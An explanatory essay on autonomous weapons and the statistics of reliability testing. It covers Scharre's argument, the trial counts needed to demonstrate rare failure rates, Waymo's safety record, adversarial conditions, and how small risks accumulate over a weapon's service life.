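# Why testing cannot rule out rare failures in complex autonomous weapons

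## What is an autonomous weapon, and how is one tested?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. Armed forces have fielded a few such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and hunt enemy radars, and they test them in trials first, as they do other weapons. Paul Scharre, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that trials can reduce the risk of such a weapon attacking the wrong thing but cannot remove it. He set aside the legal and moral debate, assumed that the weapon does its basic job lawfully under most conditions, and examined what happens when it does not.

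### Who chooses the target

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. For example, the crew firing an American HARM missile picks a radar, and the missile steers itself there by homing in on the radar's emissions. A supervised autonomous weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range, can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot. Horowitz (2016), a political scientist, counted such close-in guns among the few weapons that already had human-supervised autonomy.

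In fully autonomous operation, nobody can observe the weapon and intervene in time to correct it. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s. It flies over a wide area searching for radars and dives on one it finds. The crew that launched it does not know beforehand which radar it will attack.

In CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre gave diplomats a simple way to tell semi-autonomous weapons from supervised ones. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person to act before it continues, while a supervised one continues without waiting. The human is therefore commonly said to be "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American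 policy on these weapons, makes nearly the same distinctions but classifies supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a semi-autonomous weapon from an autonomous one. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. One particular formation of tanks qualifies, but a whole type of tank is too broad. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a difficult case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is no longer clear that a person has chosen the targets.

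Whether a weapon is used autonomously depends as much on policy as on engineering. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but its operator reportedly has to approve each attack, so the military uses it as a semi-autonomous weapon. A change of orders could remove that requirement. Trials in which an operator approves every attack test the operator and the machine together, so they are weak evidence of how the machine would perform alone.

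Human control is also only one of the things people mean by "autonomy". An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes it from the machine's complexity and from the type of decision the machine takes over, and treats all three as independent. For example, an old mechanical thermostat in an empty house runs with full autonomy, though it is very simple and the worst outcome is usually a cold room. A naval mine can be almost as simple and also acts with nobody watching, but its task is to sink ships. A self-driving car contains far more software than either. Giving its passenger a brake and a steering wheel changes it from full to supervised autonomy, at least at low speed, without changing its driving software.

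The independence of complexity and type of control matters for Scharre's argument because they affect different things. Complexity makes a system's behaviour hard to predict, while the type of control largely determines how long a weapon can keep failing, and so how much harm it could do before someone stops it. A simple, fully autonomous weapon may therefore be easier to predict than a complex, semi-autonomous one.

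### Failure, unintended engagement and exposure

Scharre defines a failure as a loss of effective control, meaning that the system no longer behaves as its operator intended. This can happen even when no part has broken. For example, an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m. works as designed, but its owner still oversleeps. The Department of Defense uses an equally broad definition, which includes failures caused by coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

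If a successful enemy trick counts as a failure, a weapon's chance of failure depends on its conditions of use, meaning the mix of places, weather, targets, bystanders and enemy actions it meets in service. That chance is not a fixed property of the machine, so the same weapon can be safe over open sea but dangerous beside an airport.

The failure that matters most here is the unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. It can kill friendly troops or civilians, or escalate a crisis that both sides wanted to contain. Many other failures, such as a ship's gun ignoring an incoming missile, are serious but do not involve a mistaken attack. Designers have to trade these errors against each other, since a weapon that never fired would cause no unintended engagements but would have no military use. The Department accepts this trade-off and aims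 to reduce the risk to an acceptable level while keeping the weapon effective.

An observed failure rate is the number of failures per exposure, where an exposure is one occasion on which a given failure could occur, such as one air-defence battery seeing one friendly aircraft. Suppose that over a campaign a battery tracks 2,000 friendly aircraft and fires at one of them, and also fires at ten enemy missiles. Its observed failure rate is one in 2,000. Dividing by the number of shots instead would give one in eleven, which is the share of its shots that were fired at friendly aircraft. For a weapon that runs continuously, failures per hour may be a more natural measure.

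### The stages of testing

The military uses trials and analysis, which it calls test and evaluation, to judge whether a system works and is safe enough to field. This includes verification, which checks that the system meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the American defence secretary, links verification to developmental testing and validation to operational testing in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024).

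A weapon can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a weapon required to tell two models of radar apart may do so flawlessly and still be useless, or worse, if the enemy has since bought a third model. The Board describes this as a persistent problem in large programmes, because planners fix the requirements early, operational testing sometimes comes years later, and the adversary's capabilities change in between.

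Engineers first test sensors, fuzes and pieces of software separately, then in combination. Faults are easiest to find and trace at this stage, but many survive. Scharre cites a software-engineering handbook's industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even these lower rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, although many of them might never matter. Scharre notes that NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero. But that software had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers, a method he considers unfeasible for programs of many millions of lines. Tests of single parts also miss problems that arise only when parts that work on their own interact.

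Simulation lets testers run engagements that would be too dangerous, expensive or rare to stage, and repeat them with one condition changed. It can show how the weapon's software responds to a great many combinations of targets and weather. The results are only as accurate as the simulation's model of the world. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, therefore wants digital models coupled with live data, so that testers can use the data to correct the models.

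In developmental trials, engineers fire the assembled weapon at target drones or decoys on an instrumented range and compare the results with the specification. These trials are the first to expose the whole system to real heat, vibration and radar clutter, and they reveal faults in how its parts work together. Conditions are still controlled, because the testers know where every target is and have normally cleared the area of bystanders.

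American law defines operational trials as field tests under realistic conditions, meant to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable in combat for "typical military users". An ordinary crew may misread a display that the designers found obvious, leave the weapon in the wrong mode, or trust it in a situation that the specifications didn't mention, and a trial without such a crew would not reveal these mistakes. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes the service's traditional sequence, in which an aircraft system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing and one that passes is cleared for the field. Even operational trials are not fully realistic, because nobody is trying to kill the crew.

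An autonomous weapon needs retesting after any change, because the earlier results came from a different version. A software update can repair one fault and introduce another, so testers repeat earlier tests to confirm that the safety features still work, and add new tests for any new capabilities.

Removing human operators creates new testing problems, according to *Autonomous Systems*, from the developmental test office of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). One reason is that when a pilot flies an aircraft, testers can rely on the pilot to handle many unusual situations, because the service has trained and examined the pilot separately. An autonomous weapon has to handle those situations itself, so the tests must cover that too. The department has issued separate guidance for operational testing, in *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*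 (2024), and for developmental testing, in the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

### Written rules and learned rules

How much a test proves also depends on the kind of software inside the weapon. In older systems, programmers wrote the rules, such as treating an object as a missile if it flies above a certain speed and descends at a certain angle. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, places the Aegis naval system and the Patriot air-defence system in this class. Both have been involved in tragic accidents, but engineers could afterwards trace each action to the rule that produced it.

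Software that learns from data has no such list. Its developers show it many examples, such as images with the vehicles labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The result often works very well, but the developers cannot tell from those numbers why it gives a particular answer. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks were given images that look to people like static or wavy lines, and labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. A person reviewing the program would have been unlikely to predict these errors.

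According to the National Academies, a learned model is certain to meet conditions in service that were absent from its training data, and to behave in unanticipated ways. They recommend monitoring the model, retraining it on the new conditions, and then testing it again on both the new conditions and the old. In 2023 they judged that the Air Force's separate phases of developmental and operational testing, which had served it well for some 70 years, did not suit this kind of software. Software that follows written rules can also behave unexpectedly. Scharre points out that when there are enough rules, nobody can check every combination.

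### Scharre's claim

Scharre thought that under normal conditions autonomous weapons might well make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and he did not argue that they make more. His claim has three parts, and each needs its own kind of support.

He held that better test and evaluation can reduce the risk of failure but cannot eliminate it. Testers see a finite number of trials, under conditions they have chosen or thought of, and have to use that evidence to draw a conclusion about a much larger and less orderly world.

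Scharre also held that as a weapon grows more complex, its operators may find it harder to know its limits and the conditions under which it will fail. He rejected the common description of complex autonomous systems as "unpredictable", because such a system may behave predictably and safely nearly all the time. But nobody can confirm that it will do so under every condition, so a commander cannot be sure which situations to keep the weapon out of. Scharre thought the risks of extremely simple weapons might be manageable, provided that people use them only in limited, controlled settings.

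The last and boldest part of his claim is that failures in complex systems may be unlikely, but "over a long enough time horizon they are inevitable". This part is about accumulated use, and it could be true even where the claim about knowledge is not. Suppose crews completely understand a simple weapon and know it has a one in 100,000 chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If they keep using it and that chance stays the same, the weapon will almost certainly shoot down a friendly aircraft eventually. An opaque weapon that a navy uses once, over an empty stretch of sea, may never fail, even though nobody could have identified its limits beforehand. Failure is therefore inevitable only if the failure rate does not fall towards zero as use continues, and engineers who repair each fault as it appears are trying to make it fall that way.

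## How many trials would show that a failure is rare?

Scharre's claim about testing is based on the fact that testers see only a finite number of trials. We can use elementary probability to work out how much a given number of trials can prove, and for rare failures the number needed soon exceeds what a weapon programme could run.

### The trial count

Suppose a weapon has a probability p of failing at each exposure. Its chance of getting through one trial without failing is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers want n to be large enough that a weapon with a failure rate of p or worse would probably not pass. By convention they allow such a weapon a 5 percent chance of passing, which statisticians call 95 percent confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

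n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Showing that a failure is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many trials.

| Claim: the weapon fails less often than | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
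| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The formula also works in reverse. Suppose a programme fires 30 missiles without a failure. The highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but 30 firings are too few to show that.

If the testers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, and leave the weapon unchanged after it occurs, they need about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p, which means 473 trials for a claim of one in 100. Thirty firings with one failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 15 percent. Deciding beforehand matters because extending a test after a failure gives a bad weapon a second way to pass. If the testers plan on 299 clean trials but extend the test to 473 if they see one failure, a weapon that fails exactly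 one time in 100 will pass about 7.6 percent of the time.

When a trial reveals a fault, engineers usually want to repair it. The repair may work, do nothing, or introduce a worse fault, and the earlier trials don't show which. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the trials since the repair. If a weapon fails on trial 29,000 of a planned 30,000 and is then repaired, the count of trials restarts at zero.

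This rule discards a lot of evidence, since a weapon whose failures are getting steadily rarer is presumably improving. Statistical models can extrapolate from such a history, but the improvement slows down. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the testing of a command-and-control program. After 40 failures, the program had run for a total of 6,380 seconds, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 seconds, and the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had raised the estimate less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are removed early, while those that remain are harder to find, and repairing them improves reliability less. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused an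 error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

### Failure rates of one in a billion

Civil aviation requires failures to be much rarer than any in the table. The figure most often quoted for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a critical system that just met this standard would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the 3/p rule, demonstrating that a system meets the standard would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft.

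In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that met it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. The expected wait for a failure would be over 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Butler and Finelli noted that programmes can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

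They then looked at two ways around the problem. The first was to extrapolate from a history of repairs. They took failure data from six programs and assumed, generously, that each program would keep improving at the rate seen so far. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The second was redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely never see this happen, so they might conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about a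 thousand. Versions are likely to share failures because different programmers make similar mistakes and find the same inputs difficult. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

Some software can be tested enough to show that failures are rare. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reports an automated set-up that ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core. A 32-core computer running at that speed would finish the 4.6 million tests needed for a one-in-a-million claim in about eight minutes. This works for small programs that give a single answer to a single input, when a second program can check the answers. For software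 that runs continuously, Ashmore restates the requirement as 4.6 million hours, which he concedes is barely plausible. A weapon's targeting software is closer to this second kind, because its input is a changing scene.

### What a clean record lets one predict

A 95 percent confidence level means that a weapon with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a weapon that has passed has a 95 percent chance of a failure rate below p, because that chance also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the test. A commander would probably rather know the chance that the weapon will get through the next 100 hours without failing.

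Littlewood and Strigini answered that question with Bayesian statistics, which combines what an observer believed beforehand with what the test showed. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for a further t hours is:

R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

Here a and b express the prior belief. They act roughly like a number of failures already seen and a number of hours already run. An observer with almost no prior knowledge can set a to 1 and b to 0, which reduces the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). This equals one half when t equals t₀, so after 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The observer can be 95 percent sure of avoiding failure only for about the next 53 hours. If the system had failed once during the test, and nobody had changed it, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure would fall to a quarter.

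A stronger prior belief gives a better forecast, but the forecast then depends mostly on that belief rather than on the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours but is tested for only 1,000. To conclude from the test that the system met the requirement, an observer would have had to believe beforehand that it had a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours. The test would have raised that estimate by only four percentage points.

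An observer might base such a belief on the maker's record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good systems in a row give 86 percent, which is encouraging but far from certainty. The figure holds only if the sixth system resembles the first five and someone has established that those five were that reliable.

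Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment was faithful and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can afford to collect.

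Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood points to airliners whose years of service confirmed the safety claims engineers had made before the aircraft flew. But no one can know that a system is this reliable before it enters service, which is when a military has to decide whether to field a weapon.

### The self-driving record

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND. Google's test fleet had by then driven 1.3 million miles. Road traffic in the United States was killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show at 95 percent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, assuming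 it equalled the human one, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before they went on sale, at least in terms of deaths and injuries.

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had logged 271.3 million driverless miles carrying passengers in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo produced these figures itself, but it takes the crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body,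 separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police.

For injuries, this is strong evidence. Human drivers cause injuries often enough that Kalra and Paddock had thought a few million miles without one could be sufficient. The evidence on deaths is still weaker. At the national rate in RAND's report, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing with 95 percent confidence that the taxis' rate is lower. The national rate also includes motorways and motorcycles, so it is only a rough comparison for city taxis. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) made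 the same point when the passenger mileage was 96 million, a distance over which chance alone could produce no deaths or several.

Small crash counts make estimates uncertain even in a record this large. The 95 percent reduction in the most serious crashes rests on about three crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 58. That gap is much too wide to be luck, but the figures for single cities are weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo reports no serious crashes, a 100 percent reduction, over 8.6 million miles in which human drivers would have had about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15 percent of the time. By contrast, a report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's serious crash rate at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that a single incident makes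 up a third of the statistical case. The report also compares Waymo with professional drivers, while Waymo compares itself with everyone on the road.

### Why weapons cannot gather such a record in peacetime

Waymo's cars collected their miles while carrying paying passengers in ordinary traffic, which is what engineers built them for. A weapon does its real job only in war, so in peacetime someone has to stage every engagement, with a target, a range, a crew and often a weapon that the trial destroys. A Harpy, for example, destroys itself when it dives on a radar. At ten firings a day, every day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years, and engineers would have to leave the weapon unchanged throughout.

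Some exposures are much easier to collect. An air-defence battery with its launchers locked can watch passing aircraft and record which ones it would have fired at. At 500 aircraft a day, it will reach 30,000 in two months. Testers should want this evidence, because a battery that mistakes airliners for missiles in peacetime is unlikely to do better in war. But a clean record is only weak evidence that the battery would be safe in battle. The airliners fly known routes and broadcast who they are, and no one is jamming the radar. In war, the battery might have to recognise a damaged friendly aircraft returning off course with its radio dead, while real missiles are in the air.

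Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, argues from experience with self-driving cars that only real-world testing uncovers some hidden faults, and that governments should therefore build physical ranges for testing AI weapons. This seems right. A range that raised the number of realistic trials from 30 to 300 would expose many common faults and cut the failure rate that testers could rule out from about one in ten to one in 100. But one in 100 is still far too high for a battery that will encounter thousands of friendly aircraft.

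Military designers also face a conflict that car makers mostly don't. Littlewood and Strigini observe that protecting against an enemy tends to call for sophisticated technology, while protecting against the system's own faults calls for simple, conservative design. They note that this conflict is why military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones.

### What the formula assumes

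The figures in the table are for the best case, in which the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the test conditions match the conditions of use.

Trials are not independent if they resemble each other too closely. A program given exactly the same input will normally pass every time or fail every time. Suppose testers fly ten scenarios 30 times each, vary almost nothing between repeats, and see no failures. For detecting software faults, those 300 flights may count as little more than ten trials. Ten clean trials rule out only failure rates above 26 percent, whereas 300 independent ones would rule out rates above 1 percent. Repeats can still reveal faults that depend on timing or on a worn part.

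Developers change software every few weeks or months, and strictly speaking, each version needs its own count. Waymo's 271 million miles don't meet that standard, because the company kept developing its software and vehicles while the miles accumulated. The total reflects an average across versions, so an unusually bad update could go unnoticed for a while. A weapon that is seldom used between updates might not produce enough data for a meaningful average.

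It matters most that the tests match the conditions of use. Littlewood writes that nobody can test a program in one environment and calculate from the results how reliable it will be in another. The operators of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station originally wanted protection software that would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The software was tested intensively before the station got its licence, but the tests did not reproduce the mix of demands that a real reactor would make, so they could not directly support a claim about its failure rate. The experts settled on one in 1,000, which proved sufficient after a second look at the station's wider safety case. Waymo's driverless cars have a narrower version of the problem. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that they drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand, and Waymo's current cities get little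 snow. Its record therefore can't show how the cars would cope with a Minnesota winter.

Trials can greatly understate a weapon's failure rate when their conditions differ from those of war. The overall failure rate is the weighted average Σwᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of exposures that happen under condition i and pᵢ is the probability that the weapon fails under that condition. Suppose a weapon mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles only under one type of jamming, and does so one time in ten under that jamming. If testers use that jamming in one trial out of 5,000, the overall failure rate in their trials is one in 50,000, and the weapon has a 55 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If it does, the testers would claim a rate below one in 10,000. If the jamming is present for one exposure in five during a war, the weapon will fail once in 50 exposures, which is 1,000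 times its rate in the trials.

### An enemy who looks for the weak point

The mix of conditions in war already differs from the mix in the trials, and an enemy can change it further on purpose. Bad weather doesn't become more common because a car drives badly in it, but an enemy who notices that one type of jamming confuses a battery will use that jamming whenever possible. In the example, this raises the failure rate from one in 50 towards one in ten.

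The enemy increases the share wᵢ, in the weighted average, of whichever condition has the highest pᵢ. The more he succeeds, the closer the weapon's failure rate comes to its rate under the worst condition he can create. Randomly drawn trials provide very little evidence about that worst case. A weapon could complete 30,000 trials without a failure and still fail every time under a condition that never came up in them.

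The enemy can run trials too. He learns something from each decoy about what the battery will fire at, and he can keep whatever works. Scharre's example of images that looked like static but fooled image-recognition networks came from this sort of search. Researchers repeatedly altered the images and kept the changes that raised the network's confidence. A tester who only took photographs would probably never have found one.

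The enemy's ability to cause failures is limited, because he often can't see why a trick worked, or whether it worked at all, and there are many conditions he can't produce. He will usually be trying to make the weapon miss, which is a failure but not an unintended engagement. However, the same trick can cause both. Jamming meant to hide an attacking aircraft may also stop a battery from recognising a friendly one, and an enemy short of missiles may welcome his opponent's batteries shooting down their own side's aircraft. Testers can also search for weaknesses and include known tricks in their trials far more often than they would occur by chance, but this only helps with tricks the testers think of. If the enemy finds another, engineers may be able to repair the weapon once its crews have noticed the problem, but the repaired version starts with no trials, and the enemy can begin probing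 it as soon as it is deployed.

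## Why do rare failures become almost certain over long use?

Over a war or several decades of service, a weapon may have many times more chances to fail than it had in testing. A failure too rare to show up in testing can then become likely, and may happen repeatedly.

### How small risks add up

If a weapon has a probability p of failing at each exposure, its chance of getting through n exposures without a failure is (1 − p)^n, just as it was for trials. So:

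chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of failures, meaning the average over many forces in the same position, is np. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np), so the chance of a failure depends only on np. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, the figures are:

| Exposures | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
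| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% |

After 10,000 exposures the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one failure is only 63 percent. Some forces would have had two or three by then, and 37 percent would have had none.

Exposures build up fastest in software that runs continuously. Butler and Finelli note that real-time programs often process between 10 and 100 sets of inputs per second. At ten per second, a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on each input would fail about once every three years of running. Among a thousand copies, one would fail about every 28 hours. In practice, successive inputs are often nearly identical, so failures would tend to come in bursts, with longer gaps between the bursts.

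If a weapon completes N trials without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Over M exposures in service, the expected number of failures is then below about 3M/N. For example, 30,000 clean trials are compatible with 100 failures in a million exposures. The true number may be much lower, perhaps zero, but the trials can't show that. After those trials, an observer with almost no prior knowledge who used the Bayesian formula from the previous section would give the weapon only a 3 percent chance of getting through the million exposures without failing. To bring the limit down to one expected failure, testers would need three times as many clean trials as the weapon will have exposures in service.

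Scharre used similar numbers to show how a low failure rate can mislead. If testers told policymakers that a weapon had a one in ten chance of attacking friendly forces, the policymakers would probably refuse to field it. If the verified rate were one in 10,000, they might reasonably think the weapon safe. But it may encounter friendly forces millions of times in a large campaign, as the Patriot did in 2003, and would then mistakenly attack them hundreds of times. Policymakers therefore need an estimate of the number of encounters as well as the failure rate.

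People may also disagree widely about the failure rate. Scharre quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote an appendix to the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 flights, while its managers put it at one in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost Columbia in 2003, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 100 flights was 63 percent by the engineers' estimate and 0.1 percent by the managers'. Test flights could hardly have settled the argument, since NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to rule out even the engineers' figure.

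### Is failure really inevitable?

If the failure rate stays constant above zero, the chance of at least one failure approaches 100 percent as use continues. Scharre's claim then holds, but strictly only for unlimited use. If the failure rate falls, the claim may not hold even for unlimited use.

A weapon can be certain to fail eventually even if its chance of failing falls towards zero with each exposure. Suppose that chance is one in two at the first exposure, one in three at the second, one in four at the third, and so on. The weapon's chance of surviving 999 exposures is one in 1,000, and it shrinks towards zero as exposures continue. If the chances of failing are instead one in four, one in nine, one in 16, and so on, the weapon has an even chance of never failing. For independent exposures, failure is certain in the long run if the chances of failing add up to an infinite total. If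 the total is finite, the weapon has some chance of never failing, provided that failure is not certain at any single exposure.

Repair is the main reason to expect the failure rate to fall. But engineers can only repair faults they know about, and in service they often learn of a fault because the weapon has failed. Repairing it then reduces the number of later failures, but to prevent the first, engineers have to find the fault some other way, such as by investigating a near miss or doing more tests.

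One way to describe improvement through repair is a power law, in which the expected number of failures after t hours of use is:

expected failures = a·t^b

Here a sets the scale, and b determines how the failure rate changes over time. If b is 1, the rate is constant. If b is between 0 and 1, failures become less frequent, but their total still grows without limit. With b = 0.5, a weapon that failed ten times in its first 1,000 hours would have failed 100 times by 100,000 hours. By then it would be failing about once every 2,000 hours, compared with once every 200 hours at the 1,000-hour mark.

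Littlewood and Strigini described a command-and-control program that improved at about this pace, with a b of about 0.48 between its 40th and 130th failures. This is only one program, but they consistently saw similar diminishing returns in their other work.

Some programs improve much faster. In one that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over five repairs. The trend they fitted implies that each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter. In the other five programs, the average repair cut the failure rate by 42 to 97 percent, depending on the program. If repairs keep cutting the failure rate to a quarter, each new fault takes about four times as long to appear as the last, so running the program for ten times as long adds fewer than two failures. The total number of failures still has no upper limit, but it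 grows very slowly.

Four weapons that each fail ten times in their first 1,000 hours could therefore have very different futures:

| How the failure rate changes | Expected failures by 100,000 hours | Expected failures by 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| It follows the power law with b = 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Each repair cuts it to about a quarter | about 13 | about 17 |
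| The weapon has 12 equally frequent faults, and every repair works | 12 | 12 |

Only the weapon with 12 faults has a finite total number of failures. It follows a simple model from Littlewood and Strigini, in which a program starts with a limited number of faults and engineers remove each one the first time it causes a failure, so the program can't fail more times than it has faults. This holds in service only if every repair works without adding a new fault and the conditions of use don't change in a way that makes the old design wrong.

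The last faults in a weapon may take longer to appear than anyone will use it. In 1984, Edward Adams published an analysis of IBM customers' reports from 1975 to 1980, which identified faults that would each cause an error about once in 5,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe these as a third of the faults, whereas Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, describes them as the subject of a third of the reports. The difference matters because a third of the faults may cause very few of the failures. Ladkin concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from removing a small number of frequent faults early, which suggests that the rare ones caused much less than a third of the failures.

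Wide use exposes rare faults. If a fault causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation, the owner of one machine would almost certainly never see it. But 1,000 machines running continuously would encounter it about once every five years. If their software contained 100 such faults, the machines would have about 20 failures a year in total until engineers removed the faults.

Updates can keep adding to a weapon's total risk of failure by introducing new faults. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) points out that there is no upper limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that models of improving reliability tend to miss this because they assume repairs work. Suppose each yearly update to a weapon has a 5 percent chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure before the next update. Over 20 years, the chance of at least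 one such failure is 64 percent, even if the rest of the weapon works perfectly. If updates with the same risk continued forever, failure would be certain.

Littlewood and Strigini note that software with no faults never fails, while hardware always fails eventually. In their 2011 article, they argue that good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate, and that this is useful when assessing long-lived systems. If engineers are right to think that a program has a 30 percent chance of having no faults, its chance of ever failing is at most 70 percent, however long it is used.

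This is an exception to Scharre's claim, but it covers only the program. The weapon's sensors and wiring can still break. Even if the program has no mistakes, the weapon can also attack a friendly vehicle that its sensors can't distinguish from an enemy one.

### How likely is failure before the weapon retires?

Armed forces retire their weapons, so a failure that is certain over unlimited use may never happen. The chance that it happens before the weapon is retired depends on np, where p is the failure rate and n is now the number of exposures over the weapon's whole service life. Suppose two weapons both have a failure rate of one in 10,000. An army that launches the first, a radar-hunting munition, 200 times before retiring it has a 2 percent chance of ever seeing the failure. The second, an air-defence system, encounters friendly aircraft a million times and will attack them about 100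 times. Calling failure "inevitable" exaggerates the first weapon's risk and leaves out how often the second will fail.

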